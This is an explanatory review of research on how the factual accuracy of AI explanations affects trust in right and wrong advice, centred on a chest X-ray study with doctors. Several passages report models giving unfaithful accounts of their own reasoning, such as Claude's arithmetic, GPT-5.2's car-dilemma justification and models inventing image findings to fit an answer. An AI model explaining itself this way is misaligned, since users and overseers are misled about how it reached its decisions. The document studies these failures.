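# Factual accuracy of AI explanations and its effect on trust in right and wrong advice

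## Advice, explanations and the four ways they can be right or wrong

Many AI systems that help people make decisions give both advice, such as a diagnosis or a recommended action, and an explanation, usually a short text meant to show why the person should accept the advice. Either can be correct when the other is not. An explanation's factual accuracy is the extent to which its statements about the case and the world are true. Researchers in human-AI decision-making study how the correctness of the advice and the accuracy of the explanation together affect what people believe and do. Many of their examples come from medicine, where a doctor can often check the explanation against an image.

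In an invented example, a man arrives at a hospital with a fever and a cough. An AI system reads his chest X-ray and returns the label "pneumonia" with two sentences of explanation: there is an opacity (a white area where the image should be dark) in the lower lobe of the right lung, and there is no fluid around the lungs. The man does have pneumonia, and both sentences are true. A doctor who checks the X-ray can see the white area in the described location.

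For the same man and the same label, the text could instead place the opacity in the left lung and mention a catheter in a central vein, when he has neither. The advice would be as good as before, but a doctor who checked the reasons would have grounds to doubt it. Such mistakes are ordinary. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of clinical reasoning about chest X-rays, uses an opacity on the wrong side and an invented catheter as its examples of low-scoring statements.

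A second patient, a woman recovering from surgery, also has an opacity at the base of the right lung. Hers is caused by atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that can look much like pneumonia on a film. The system returns "pneumonia" for her too, and this time the advice is wrong. If it comes with the text about the right lung, the explanation contains no factual error for the doctor to notice. If the text is instead the one about the left lung and the catheter, a doctor who compares it with the film will see that they don't match and may rightly begin to doubt the label.

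| | Accurate text (opacity on the right, no fluid) | Inaccurate text (opacity on the left, a catheter) |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (the man has pneumonia) | "Convincing": true reasons for a true conclusion | "Confusing": false reasons for a true conclusion |
| Wrong advice (the woman has a collapsed lung) | "Misleading": true reasons for a false conclusion | "Revealing": false reasons for a false conclusion |

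The names in quotation marks come from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment on chest X-rays with doctors and medical students. An explanation is matched when it is accurate and the advice is right (convincing), or when it is inaccurate and the advice is wrong (revealing). It is mismatched in the other two cells. Real explanations mix true and false statements, so the columns are better read as "more accurate" and "less accurate".

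Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, drew up a similar scheme for identifying birds from photographs, but they called an explanation "correct" if it fit the species the AI named, even if the AI named the wrong one. This is closer to coherence with the advice, which means that the explanation would support the conclusion if it were true. The woman's accurate text is dangerous because it is both factually accurate and coherent with the advice.

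### Why the combinations occur

An AI system can give a right answer with false reasons because its explanation is often not a record of how it reached the answer. In Kayser and colleagues' system, the model first predicts a label, then generates a text from that label and its internal representation of the image. The text therefore builds on the label even when the label is wrong. For example, the model writes about pneumonia because it has already output "pneumonia". Faithfulness is how far a text reports what actually led to the answer, and plausibility is how convincing it seems. Neither is the same as factual accuracy.

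A model can also reach the right label while making little use of the evidence it describes, because the patient's history or the wording of the question may give the answer away. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, tested this by replacing the images in Italian medical exam questions with blank placeholders. One question asked about round marks on a chest X-ray. Without the X-ray, GPT-5-mini still correctly answered that the marks were electrodes for a heart tracing, and cited their regular spacing and position on the skin. Felizzi and colleagues suggest that the models settle on an answer first and build the visual justification afterwards, though they infer this order from outputs and did not observe it inside the model. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found a similar pattern when they removed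 images altogether. The models seldom mentioned the shortcuts they might have used, and tended to describe an image that would support their answer.

This can happen even when the evidence is present. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) paired real radiographs with synthetic photographs of patients and found that models invented details in the photograph that fitted the diagnosis the radiograph suggested. When that diagnosis is right, the result is a confusing explanation. Some graders now check for this. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), a benchmark of 32 real patient cases, describes a rule for multiple-choice questions that fails an answer if it reaches the correct option by misreading the image.

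The misleading combination arises more simply, because a true observation is usually compatible with more than one conclusion. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a patient with tick-borne encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. The model correctly identified the fever, the raised cell count in the spinal fluid, the abnormal brain scan and the positive antibody test. It then diagnosed acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, a different disease in which the immune system attacks the brain. A reader who checked the four findings would have found them all accurate.

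Accurate observations can mislead readers when they fit the wrong advice, but sometimes they contradict it. In a case from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 described a slender heart and low, flattened diaphragms on a chest X-ray, which are signs of overinflated lungs, and then concluded that the X-ray was normal. The description was accurate, but its conflict with the wrong conclusion gives an attentive reader a warning.

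The encephalitis paper also has an example of false reasons with a false conclusion. A patient had a malformed cluster of blood vessels in the brain, with bleeding. The model reported cysts and the head of a tapeworm larva that were not there, and diagnosed a parasitic infection. Only someone who can read the scan can tell from such false findings that the diagnosis is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and discernment

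Trust is an attitude, the person's view that the AI, or its advice, can be depended on. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Reliance is behaviour, which researchers infer from the person's final decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a bank adviser to show how trust and reliance can differ. A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down one particular recommendation. Similarly, a doctor might rate the X-ray system highly but overrule it on the woman's film because her recent surgery makes a collapsed lung more likely.

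Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. A person can avoid underreliance by accepting all advice, or overreliance by rejecting all of it, so neither rate means much alone. The goal is discernment, which means accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. Discernment requires some clue to whether the advice is right. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random and leave no detectable trace, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. An explanation could in principle supply the missing trace, as the invented catheter does.

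Team accuracy is the share of final decisions made with the AI's help that are correct. It matters most to the patient, but it is a poor measure of discernment, because someone who always copies an AI that is right 90% of the time will reach 90% accuracy without judging any of its advice.

### Deciding twice

If an experiment records only the doctor's final answer for the man, "pneumonia", we can't tell whether the advice led to that answer or the doctor would have given it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a two-step design, borrowed from older research on human advisers. Participants decide alone, see the advice (with or without an explanation), and then decide again. This design has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. However, committing to an answer before seeing the advice may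 make participants less willing to change their minds than they would be at work.

This gives two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person adopts the advice, out of those where they start out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where they start out right and the advice is wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because the answer never changes and there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

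Here are twenty invented decisions by one doctor, who says of each film whether or not it shows pneumonia.

| Advice | Doctor's first decision | Films | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | | 20 | 14 | 6 |

RAIR is calculated from the five films where the doctor was wrong and the advice was right. The doctor switched to the advice on three, so RAIR is 3/5, or 60%. RSR is calculated from the six films where the doctor was right and the advice was wrong. The doctor kept the original answer on four, so RSR is 4/6, or 67%. Across all 20 films, the doctor alone was right on 13 (65%), the AI alone on 12 (60%), and the team on 14 (70%). Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results like this, where the team is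 more accurate than either member alone.

The doctor's final decisions alone don't show whether the doctor could tell right advice from wrong. They matched the right advice on 10 of 12 films (83%) and the wrong advice on 4 of 8 (50%), a gap of 33 percentage points. But the doctor's first decisions, made before any advice appeared, already matched the right advice on 7 of the 12 films (58%) and the wrong advice on 2 of the 8 (25%), which is also a gap of 33 points. The entire gap in the final decisions could therefore have come from the doctor's own skill at reading X-rays.

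Suppose the same doctor reads the same films with a persuasive explanation beside each piece of advice, and now switches to the right advice on four of the five films and follows the wrong advice on three of the six. RAIR rises to 80% and RSR falls to 50%. Team accuracy is 7 + 4 + 3 = 14 films, the same as before. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would report that the explanations had no effect, even though they made the doctor more likely to switch to both right and wrong advice. The switch fraction, another measure that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. It rises from 5 in 11 to 7 in 11, but it does not separate the good switches from the bad ones.

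The link between the measures is simple arithmetic, so long as nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares:

team accuracy = (A + B × RAIR + C × RSR) / N

N is the number of decisions. A counts those where person and AI are both right at the outset, B those where only the AI is right, and C those where only the person is right. In the example A is 7, B is 5 and C is 6. Whether extra persuasion pays depends on B and C, and these depend on how good the AI is. Give the doctor an AI that is right on 18 films, with A at 11, B at 7 and C at 2, and the persuasive explanations lift expected team accuracy from about 83% to 88%. (Copying the AI every time would give 90%.)

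Experimenters choose the mix of right and wrong advice that participants see. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but picked the reviews so that its advice was right half the time. Morrison and colleagues also gave each participant six right and six wrong identifications. Such a mix provides enough wrong advice to study, but team accuracy in the experiment may differ from team accuracy in use. RAIR and RSR, by contrast, do not depend directly on the mix.

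These measures can show how changing only an explanation's factual accuracy, while the advice stays the same, affects people's acceptance of right and wrong advice. The man's and the woman's X-rays suggest that accurate explanations should raise acceptance in both cases, which would increase RAIR and lower RSR, but this has to be tested by experiment. If people do respond this way, it becomes unclear when an explanation is useful, since the same true sentences can help with one patient and harm the next. Studies with people also need a way to measure an explanation's quality that considers more than the text, because a rating of the text alone would be the same for the man's explanation and the woman's.

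## What it means for an explanation to be accurate

Comparing the accuracy of two texts about an X-ray requires deciding which statements count and what to check them against. Factual accuracy covers statements about the case and statements about medicine in general. A doctor can check "There is an opacity in the lower lobe of the right lung" against the film, and "Pneumonia often appears as an opacity" against a textbook.

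The count excludes the advice itself. Explanations often repeat the advice, and if that counted, every such explanation of wrong advice would contain at least one falsehood, so accuracy could not vary independently of the advice. The wording can make the advice hard to separate from the rest of the explanation. For the woman with the collapsed lung, "an opacity consistent with pneumonia" is true, because she has an opacity and pneumonia can look like that. "An opacity due to pneumonia" combines a true observation with the wrong diagnosis, and only the observation should count.

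Factual accuracy also excludes statements about how the model reached its answer, such as "I relied mainly on the opacity". These can be true or false, but a reader can't check them against the film or a textbook. Their truth is a matter of faithfulness to the system, whereas factual accuracy concerns the case itself, such as a patient's lungs or a loan applicant's finances. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, since the system may rely on convenient stand-ins for the real causes.

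### Four neighbouring properties

An explanation can be accurate without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computations inside the company's language model, Claude, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the one it had used. An explanation can also be faithful but false, as when a lender's system rejects an applicant because its records wrongly list her as unemployed, and gives her unemployment as the reason.

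Plausibility depends on the reader, so the same text can convince a patient and seem absurd to a radiologist. A text can also be plausible when its writer has seen none of the evidence it describes. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations read like descriptions of real X-rays and were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. True statements can also sound implausible. A round spot on a chest X-ray is sometimes the shadow of a nipple, which a patient worried about cancer may find hard to believe.

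A false explanation can still be coherent with the advice. For example, the text wrongly puts the man's opacity in the left lung, but an opacity there would support "pneumonia" just as well. Suppose instead that the AI labels the woman's X-ray "pneumonia" and adds that her right lung has shrunk since the operation. This explanation is accurate but not coherent with the advice, because the shrinkage points to a collapsed lung.

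Completeness is how far the explanation includes the evidence that bears on the conclusion, including the evidence against it. A long report can mention every relevant finding but misstate which conclusion one of them supports, which makes it complete but partly inaccurate. An explanation can also be true but cherry-picked. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank telling a woman that she would have got her loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request. This is true, but the bank deliberately leaves out that its system would also have approved her if she had been a man. They also count it as a fault when an explanation cites every available feature even though most of them had no effect on the decision.

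### Hard cases

An explanation can be wholly accurate and still be useless. For example, a system that diagnoses the man with pneumonia might explain that the X-ray is well exposed, his ribs are intact and his heart is a normal size. These statements are all true, but none of them is a reason to think he has pneumonia. The definition counts this explanation as accurate, which is right as long as readers don't take "accurate" to mean "good".

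Omissions are harder to classify. Suppose the woman's film also shows the right side of her diaphragm pulled upwards, a sign that the lung above it has lost volume, which strongly suggests collapse. A text that describes the opacity but leaves out the diaphragm contains no false statement. If the omission counted as an inaccuracy, a checker would have to know everything that belonged in the text, which comes close to knowing the right diagnosis. Accuracy would then no longer be separate from the quality of the advice. It is cleaner to call this text accurate, coherent and incomplete. If it also included the statement "there are no other abnormalities", it would be inaccurate as well.

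An explanation with three true statements out of four scores 75% on a simple count, whether or not its conclusion depends on the false one. If the false statement gives the man's age as 61 when he is 62, the case for pneumonia is just as strong. For a third patient, with a cough and an old scar in the lung, the false statement might be that the white area is new since last month's film, and the conclusion would depend on that error.

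Weighting each statement by how much the conclusion depends on it would separate important errors from unimportant ones, and experts who give an overall rating probably do something similar. But because the weights depend on the conclusion, a weighted score reflects coherence as well as accuracy. Unimportant errors can also be informative. The invented catheter has no bearing on whether the man has pneumonia, but it suggests that the system has misread his film.

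The last hard case is a true description that contradicts the advice, as when GPT-5 described overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal. Researchers will give this explanation a high score if they score its truth, but will fail it if they score how well it fits the advice.

### What research groups mean by "incorrect"

Experimenters score explanations in both of these ways and use the same words for the results. Kayser and colleagues come closest to measuring factual accuracy. They define correctness as how clinically and factually correct the information in an explanation is, and three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

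But they asked a different question depending on whether the radiologist judged the advice right or wrong. If right, the radiologist rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the advice in this image. If wrong, the radiologist rated how correctly it highlighted findings that would be relevant to the advice. Because both questions involve the advice, the true remarks about the man's ribs and heart would probably score badly on either, so the ratings partly measure coherence as well as truth. And because the questions differ, a 5 for right advice does not mean quite the same as a 5 for wrong advice.

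Morrison and colleagues checked each text against a field guide's description of the species the AI had named. A text that described a Cerulean Warbler as having a grey head was incorrect because the species does not have one. Instead of a text, other participants saw the three training photographs most similar to the bird being identified. These counted as correct if all three showed the named species.

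Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, asked people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They prompted the model to write some explanations that did not match its own classification, and counted these as incorrect regardless of the building's true style. They analysed only cases where the model classified the building correctly.

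An explanation can fail to match the AI's advice without being factually wrong, as one of Morrison and colleagues' cases shows. The AI identified a photograph of a Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler, and its explanation consisted of three similar photographs, all of Tennessee Warblers. The explanation counted as incorrect because it did not show the species the AI had named, yet it pointed to the right answer. Participants saw these photographs without species names, but a good birder could have used the photographs to reject the AI's advice.

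*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" in yet another sense, to mean faithfulness. Its explanations highlight part of a graph, and an explanation is correct to the extent that it highlights the part that determined the classification.

| Research group | An explanation is incorrect when | Verdict on the warbler pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | its clinical content is false, as a matter of degree | Accurate by the definition, though their rating question might lower the score |
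| Morrison and colleagues | it does not fit the class that the AI named | Incorrect |
| Spitzer and colleagues | it is not coherent with the AI's classification | Incorrect |
| Baer and colleagues | it misses what determined the classification | Unknown without examining the model |

When the advice is right, an explanation that doesn't fit it usually contains a false statement. If a building is Art Nouveau and the explanation supports that label with features of Art Deco, then either the building lacks those features or the explanation is wrong about the style. So for right advice, it is reasonable to compare the direction of the effects in the chest X-ray, bird and building experiments. It is not reasonable to compare their sizes, because Kayser and colleagues compared explanations along a graded scale, while the other two groups used explanations that they had sorted or written as plainly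 correct or incorrect.

When the advice is wrong, an explanation that is correct by one study's definition can be incorrect by the other's. Morrison and colleagues count a text as "correct" if it accurately describes the wrongly named species, even if the bird in the photograph has none of those features. In the chest X-ray experiment, a highly rated explanation of wrong advice reports findings that are on the film. An "incorrect" explanation might therefore help people reject wrong advice because it is false, as with the catheter, or because it is true, as with the warblers.

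The results for wrong advice in these two experiments therefore cannot confirm or contradict each other on the effect of factual accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues have no results for wrong advice. The differences are easy to overlook. Baer and colleagues list the bird experiment among earlier tests of correctness and describe its incorrect explanations as inconsistent with the stimuli, but the warbler pictures matched the stimulus and conflicted only with the label.

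### Why faithfulness cannot stand in for accuracy

Faithfulness is the right goal for someone auditing a model, but a faithful explanation of bad reasoning repeats its mistakes. If a model misclassifies an electrode as a tumour and its explanation describes a tumour, the explanation shows a developer what went wrong but misinforms a doctor who reads it as a description of the patient.

The way that Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure faithfulness makes the difference plain. A language model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

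score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model predicts correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The score does not depend on whether the explanation is true. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease in everyone over 50 and explain that nobody younger ever gets it. The explanation is false, but anyone who reads it can predict the model's answers perfectly, so it gets the maximum score.

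Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations of their own answers scored between 11% and 37%. They scored higher than explanations that other models, including stronger ones, wrote for the same answers, so they contain some information about how the models decide. However, 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction.

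In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with the explanation, since the numbers were equal, but the principle did not determine the model's choice.

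Faithfulness is also hard to establish, because nobody can directly observe a model's decision-making. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a different test, which compares the concepts in a question that most affect the answer with those the explanation mentions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. An experimenter who measured faithfulness instead of accuracy would be measuring the wrong property and would also face this difficulty.

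### Whether readers can tell faithful from unfaithful explanations

A reader can check the film for an opacity, but the film doesn't show whether the model used the opacity. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of what readers can tell from an explanation's text alone. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. For some suggestions, the researchers had instructed the model to give a false explanation.

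When participants ranked several responses side by side, they trusted the ones with false explanations less. When they rated each response by itself, the difference disappeared, and most of them agreed that they trusted the assistant. People usually see one answer at a time, so the separate ratings are probably closer to ordinary use. The experiment tests faithfulness only approximately, because Sharma and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the model's ordinary explanations reflected its real reasoning.

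Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested which earlier sentences a model used when it wrote later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from the step-by-step reasoning that two models wrote for simple maths problems, then had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one. Eighty graduates then tried to pick which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

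In one example, a runner does 60-metre sprints, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on the obvious candidate, the sentence that quotes the distance from the problem. This is a severe test, since deleting a filler sentence may change only the order in which the model writes things down. Still, if readers cannot reconstruct the links between sentences in a school maths problem, their impression of how a model reached a diagnosis probably deserves little weight.

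People may not notice when an explanation misleads them about a model. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict a simulated AI's classifications of graphs from highlighted regions, which overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that determined the classification. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully faithful. The explanations contained no text, and the task was designed so that prior knowledge would not help, so the result may not apply to doctors reading a written explanation of an X-ray.

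Part of the difficulty with written reasoning may be that the text does not show which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning changed its chance of reaching its final answer. Two steps in one geometry solution read like routine self-checks. One made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

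Du and colleagues then had language models, rather than people, try to identify the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but it missed most of what there was to find when the answer was right.

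## The chest X-ray experiment on accuracy and advice

Kayser and colleagues gave people with medical training a chest X-ray task with AI advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and varied the accuracy of the accompanying explanations. The experiment is the main evidence that accurate explanations help people when the advice is right and mislead them when it is wrong, but it supports some parts of that claim much better than others.

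### The task

Eighty-five doctors and medical students took part, most from Britain and Romania. They had trained in reading chest X-rays and passed a screening quiz on three of them, but none was a specialist radiologist. Kayser and colleagues wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI but could still benefit from its help. Each participant read 80 X-rays in about an hour for a voucher worth $38, and the top fifth earned double.

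Participants saw each X-ray with some background on the patient and a single finding from the AI, such as "pneumonia". They rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present, and either of the last two counted as agreeing with the AI. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. The outcome is how often participants answered correctly, which means agreeing with the AI when its advice was right and disagreeing when it was wrong.

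Kayser and colleagues chose the 80 films so that the AI was right on 56 of them (70%). The AI always reported that something was present, so all its errors were false alarms. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond when an AI misses a disease.

Three radiologists decided by majority vote whether each piece of advice was right. Agreement between any two of them was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), even after the researchers dropped films that one radiologist marked "definitely present" and another "not present". So some of the advice counted as wrong was probably defensible.

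Each participant read 20 films in each of four conditions, presented in random order: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a text, and advice with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next, but the same image classifier produced all the advice. Every film appeared equally often in every condition, with different participants, so no condition had easier films than another.

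### Heat maps and texts

A heat map is a coloured overlay on the X-ray, meant to mark the areas that most influenced the AI's label. Kayser and colleagues made theirs with Grad-CAM, a widely used method. Their classifier reduces an X-ray to a grid of 7 by 7 squares and records how strongly each of 1,024 learned visual patterns appears in each square. Grad-CAM estimates which patterns contribute most to the score for a label such as "pneumonia", and colours the squares where those patterns are strong. This produces a blurry patch over, say, the lower right lung, which indicates where the classifier found support for the label but not which visual patterns it found there.

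A heat map can be misleading even when it highlights a lesion. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of AI explanations for breast scans, the overlap can result from the image's structure or preprocessing, even if the model did not use the lesion as evidence.

The texts came from a language component attached to the same classifier. Kayser and colleagues trained it on sentences from real radiology reports, so its texts gave details such as location, size and severity, and expressed doubt the way radiologists do. The system was small, and the researchers deliberately studied an imperfect one. Its weighted AUC was 0.75, which roughly means that it would rank an X-ray with a given finding above one without it three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing.

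Before the experiment, the radiologists rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. A heat map contains no statements, so its rating mostly reflects whether it highlights the right part of the film. Heat maps generally scored higher than texts. Because a text is more specific and can be right or wrong in more ways, the researchers did not treat a 5 for a heat map as equivalent to a 5 for a text. They picked 80 of the 160 rated films, spreading the ratings as evenly as possible over the scale.

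The researchers illustrate each of their four labels with a film:

| Label | The AI's advice | Ratings of the explanations | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Pneumonia (right) | High | Participants were highly accurate, especially with text |
| Confusing | Aspiration, meaning food or fluid in the lungs (right) | Low | Participants did worse than with no explanation |
| Misleading | Alveolar haemorrhage, meaning bleeding into the lungs' air sacs (wrong) | High | Explanations led participants to agree with the wrong label |
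| Revealing | Atelectasis (wrong) | Low | Explanations helped participants notice the mistake |

These films are illustrations that fit the pattern. The evidence for the pattern has to come from all 80.

### The statistical model

Some participants read X-rays better than others, and some films are harder than others. To separate these differences from the effect of the explanations, Kayser and colleagues used a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that gives each participant an adjustment for skill and each film an adjustment for difficulty. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

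log-odds = b0 + b1·A + b2 + b3·A + b4·E + b5·E·A + participant + film

A is 1 when the advice is right and 0 when it is wrong. E is the explanation's rating minus the average rating for its type. The values of b2 to b5 differ between types of explanation, so a text can have a different effect from a heat map. When there is no explanation, the two terms with E drop out.

The b5 term is the three-way interaction between the type of explanation, its accuracy and whether the advice is right. One extra point of accuracy changes the log-odds by b4 when the advice is wrong and by b4 + b5 when it is right. If accurate explanations mislead people about wrong advice and help them with right advice, b4 should be negative and b4 + b5 positive.

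Without b5, the model would have a single effect of accuracy for both right and wrong advice. Suppose each extra point of accuracy adds 0.2 to the log-odds when the advice is right and subtracts 0.2 when it is wrong. If the advice is right 70% of the time, the estimated effect would be about 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, and accuracy would seem to hardly matter.

Kayser and colleagues compared their full model with one that included only whether the advice was right, the participant and the X-ray. The full model fitted the data significantly better (p = 0.005), but its AIC was only slightly lower (5,500.1 against 5,504.3). The AIC penalises extra terms, and lower values are better. The full model adds both the type of explanation and its accuracy, so the comparison doesn't establish that accuracy matters by itself.

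### What happened to participants' accuracy

Across all the films, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw text alone were right 7.3 percentage points less often than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less often than those who saw a heat map alone.

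This is probably because text explanations made people more inclined to agree with the AI. They agreed on 67.3% of X-rays when the only explanation was text, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, they agreed with it 10.1 percentage points more often if it came with a relatively accurate text than if it had no explanation, which is the experiment's clearest sign that a good text can mislead.

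But people also tended to agree with the advice when the text was poor. When the advice was right and the explanation was rated low, people who saw text were right 6.6 points more often than those who saw a heat map and 5.7 points more often than those who saw both. Inaccurate text is a reason to doubt the advice, but it seems to have raised less doubt than an inaccurate heat map did, which helped readers here because the advice was right.

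That explains how Kayser and colleagues could find the 10.1-point effect and yet no significant harm from mismatched explanations with text alone. Mismatched cases include both accurate explanations of wrong advice and inaccurate explanations of right advice. If text makes people agree more with the advice in both cases, their accuracy falls when the advice is wrong and rises when it is right, and the two changes can cancel out.

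Heat maps followed the expected pattern more closely, and mismatched ones lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Mismatched text and heat maps together lowered it by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Text and heat map together did best on matched cases. The model's prediction for text alone was 76.5%, and the other figures in this table follow from the differences the researchers report.

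| What accompanied the advice | Predicted accuracy on matched cases |
|---|---|
| Text and heat map | 83.6% |
| Heat map | 79.1% |
| No explanation | 77.3% |
| Text | 76.5% |

So matched text alone was no better than no explanation, and was useful only with a heat map beside it. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants could combine the two kinds of clue. The heat map might give the reader something to check the text against, though the experiment did not test this. For example, if the text puts the man's opacity in the left lung and the heat map lights up the right, the reader can tell that something is wrong.

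The paper gives two figures for the benefit of matched text with a heat map. The 6.3-point figure compares it with no explanation on matched cases, as in the table. The paper doesn't state the comparison for the 4.3-point figure, but it must be a different one. It may be the gain over the average for text with a heat map across all cases, which would fit with the 3.9-point loss for mismatched cases. The 6.3-point figure is safer to cite because its meaning is clear. The paper also doesn't state the baseline for the 4.9-point loss for heat maps, although the surrounding discussion suggests that the comparison is with no explanation.

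Running many comparisons makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance. In an appendix, Kayser and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which tightens the significance threshold to limit the expected share of false findings. Some effects then lose significance, but the benefit of matched text with a heat map, which had p < 0.005 before the correction, remains significant. The 10.1-point rise in agreement, the losses with text alone and wrong advice, and the loss with mismatched heat maps had only p < 0.05, so they were more likely to lose significance. It would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

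### What participants liked

After the task, participants ranked the four systems. Text alone had the best average rank, 1.85, followed by text with a heat map at 2.05. Slightly more people put the combination first (40.0% against 38.9%), but more also put it last. The system with no explanation averaged 2.98, and heat maps alone averaged 3.11. Participants also guessed that the AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with texts, although their advice was equally accurate.

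Radiologists may see heat maps differently. Those interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted heat maps among the most essential features of an AI for chest X-rays. One said that a heat map raised their confidence "because I can see what it saw", which assumes that the map is faithful. Some also wanted text explaining why the AI had reached its conclusion.

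After each X-ray, Kayser and colleagues also asked participants how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right. They rated text explanations highest in every situation. Participants gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI than when they disagreed, and this gap was larger for text than for heat maps. Ratings were also higher when the participant's answer was right, and they tracked accuracy about equally well for each type of explanation.

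When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less accurate the maps were, which supports the idea that a bad explanation can reveal an error. There was no such pattern for text, alone or with a heat map.

Participants took longer when they were given an explanation. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a film with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a text and 43.1 with both. The accuracy of the explanation made no significant difference to the time. Participants may not have checked each statement against the film, since false statements might then have slowed them down, but they could also have rejected obvious errors at once.

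### Did accuracy make the difference?

Kayser and colleagues randomized the type of explanation but not its accuracy. Each film had only one text, which the radiologists rated, so comparing accurate texts with inaccurate ones means comparing different films. This is a particular problem when the advice is wrong, because a text can describe real findings that fit "pneumonia" only if the film contains some, such as the collapsed lung in the earlier example. A doctor might well mistake such a film for pneumonia even without an explanation. A film with nothing resembling pneumonia would tend to get a low-rated text and would also be easier to judge.

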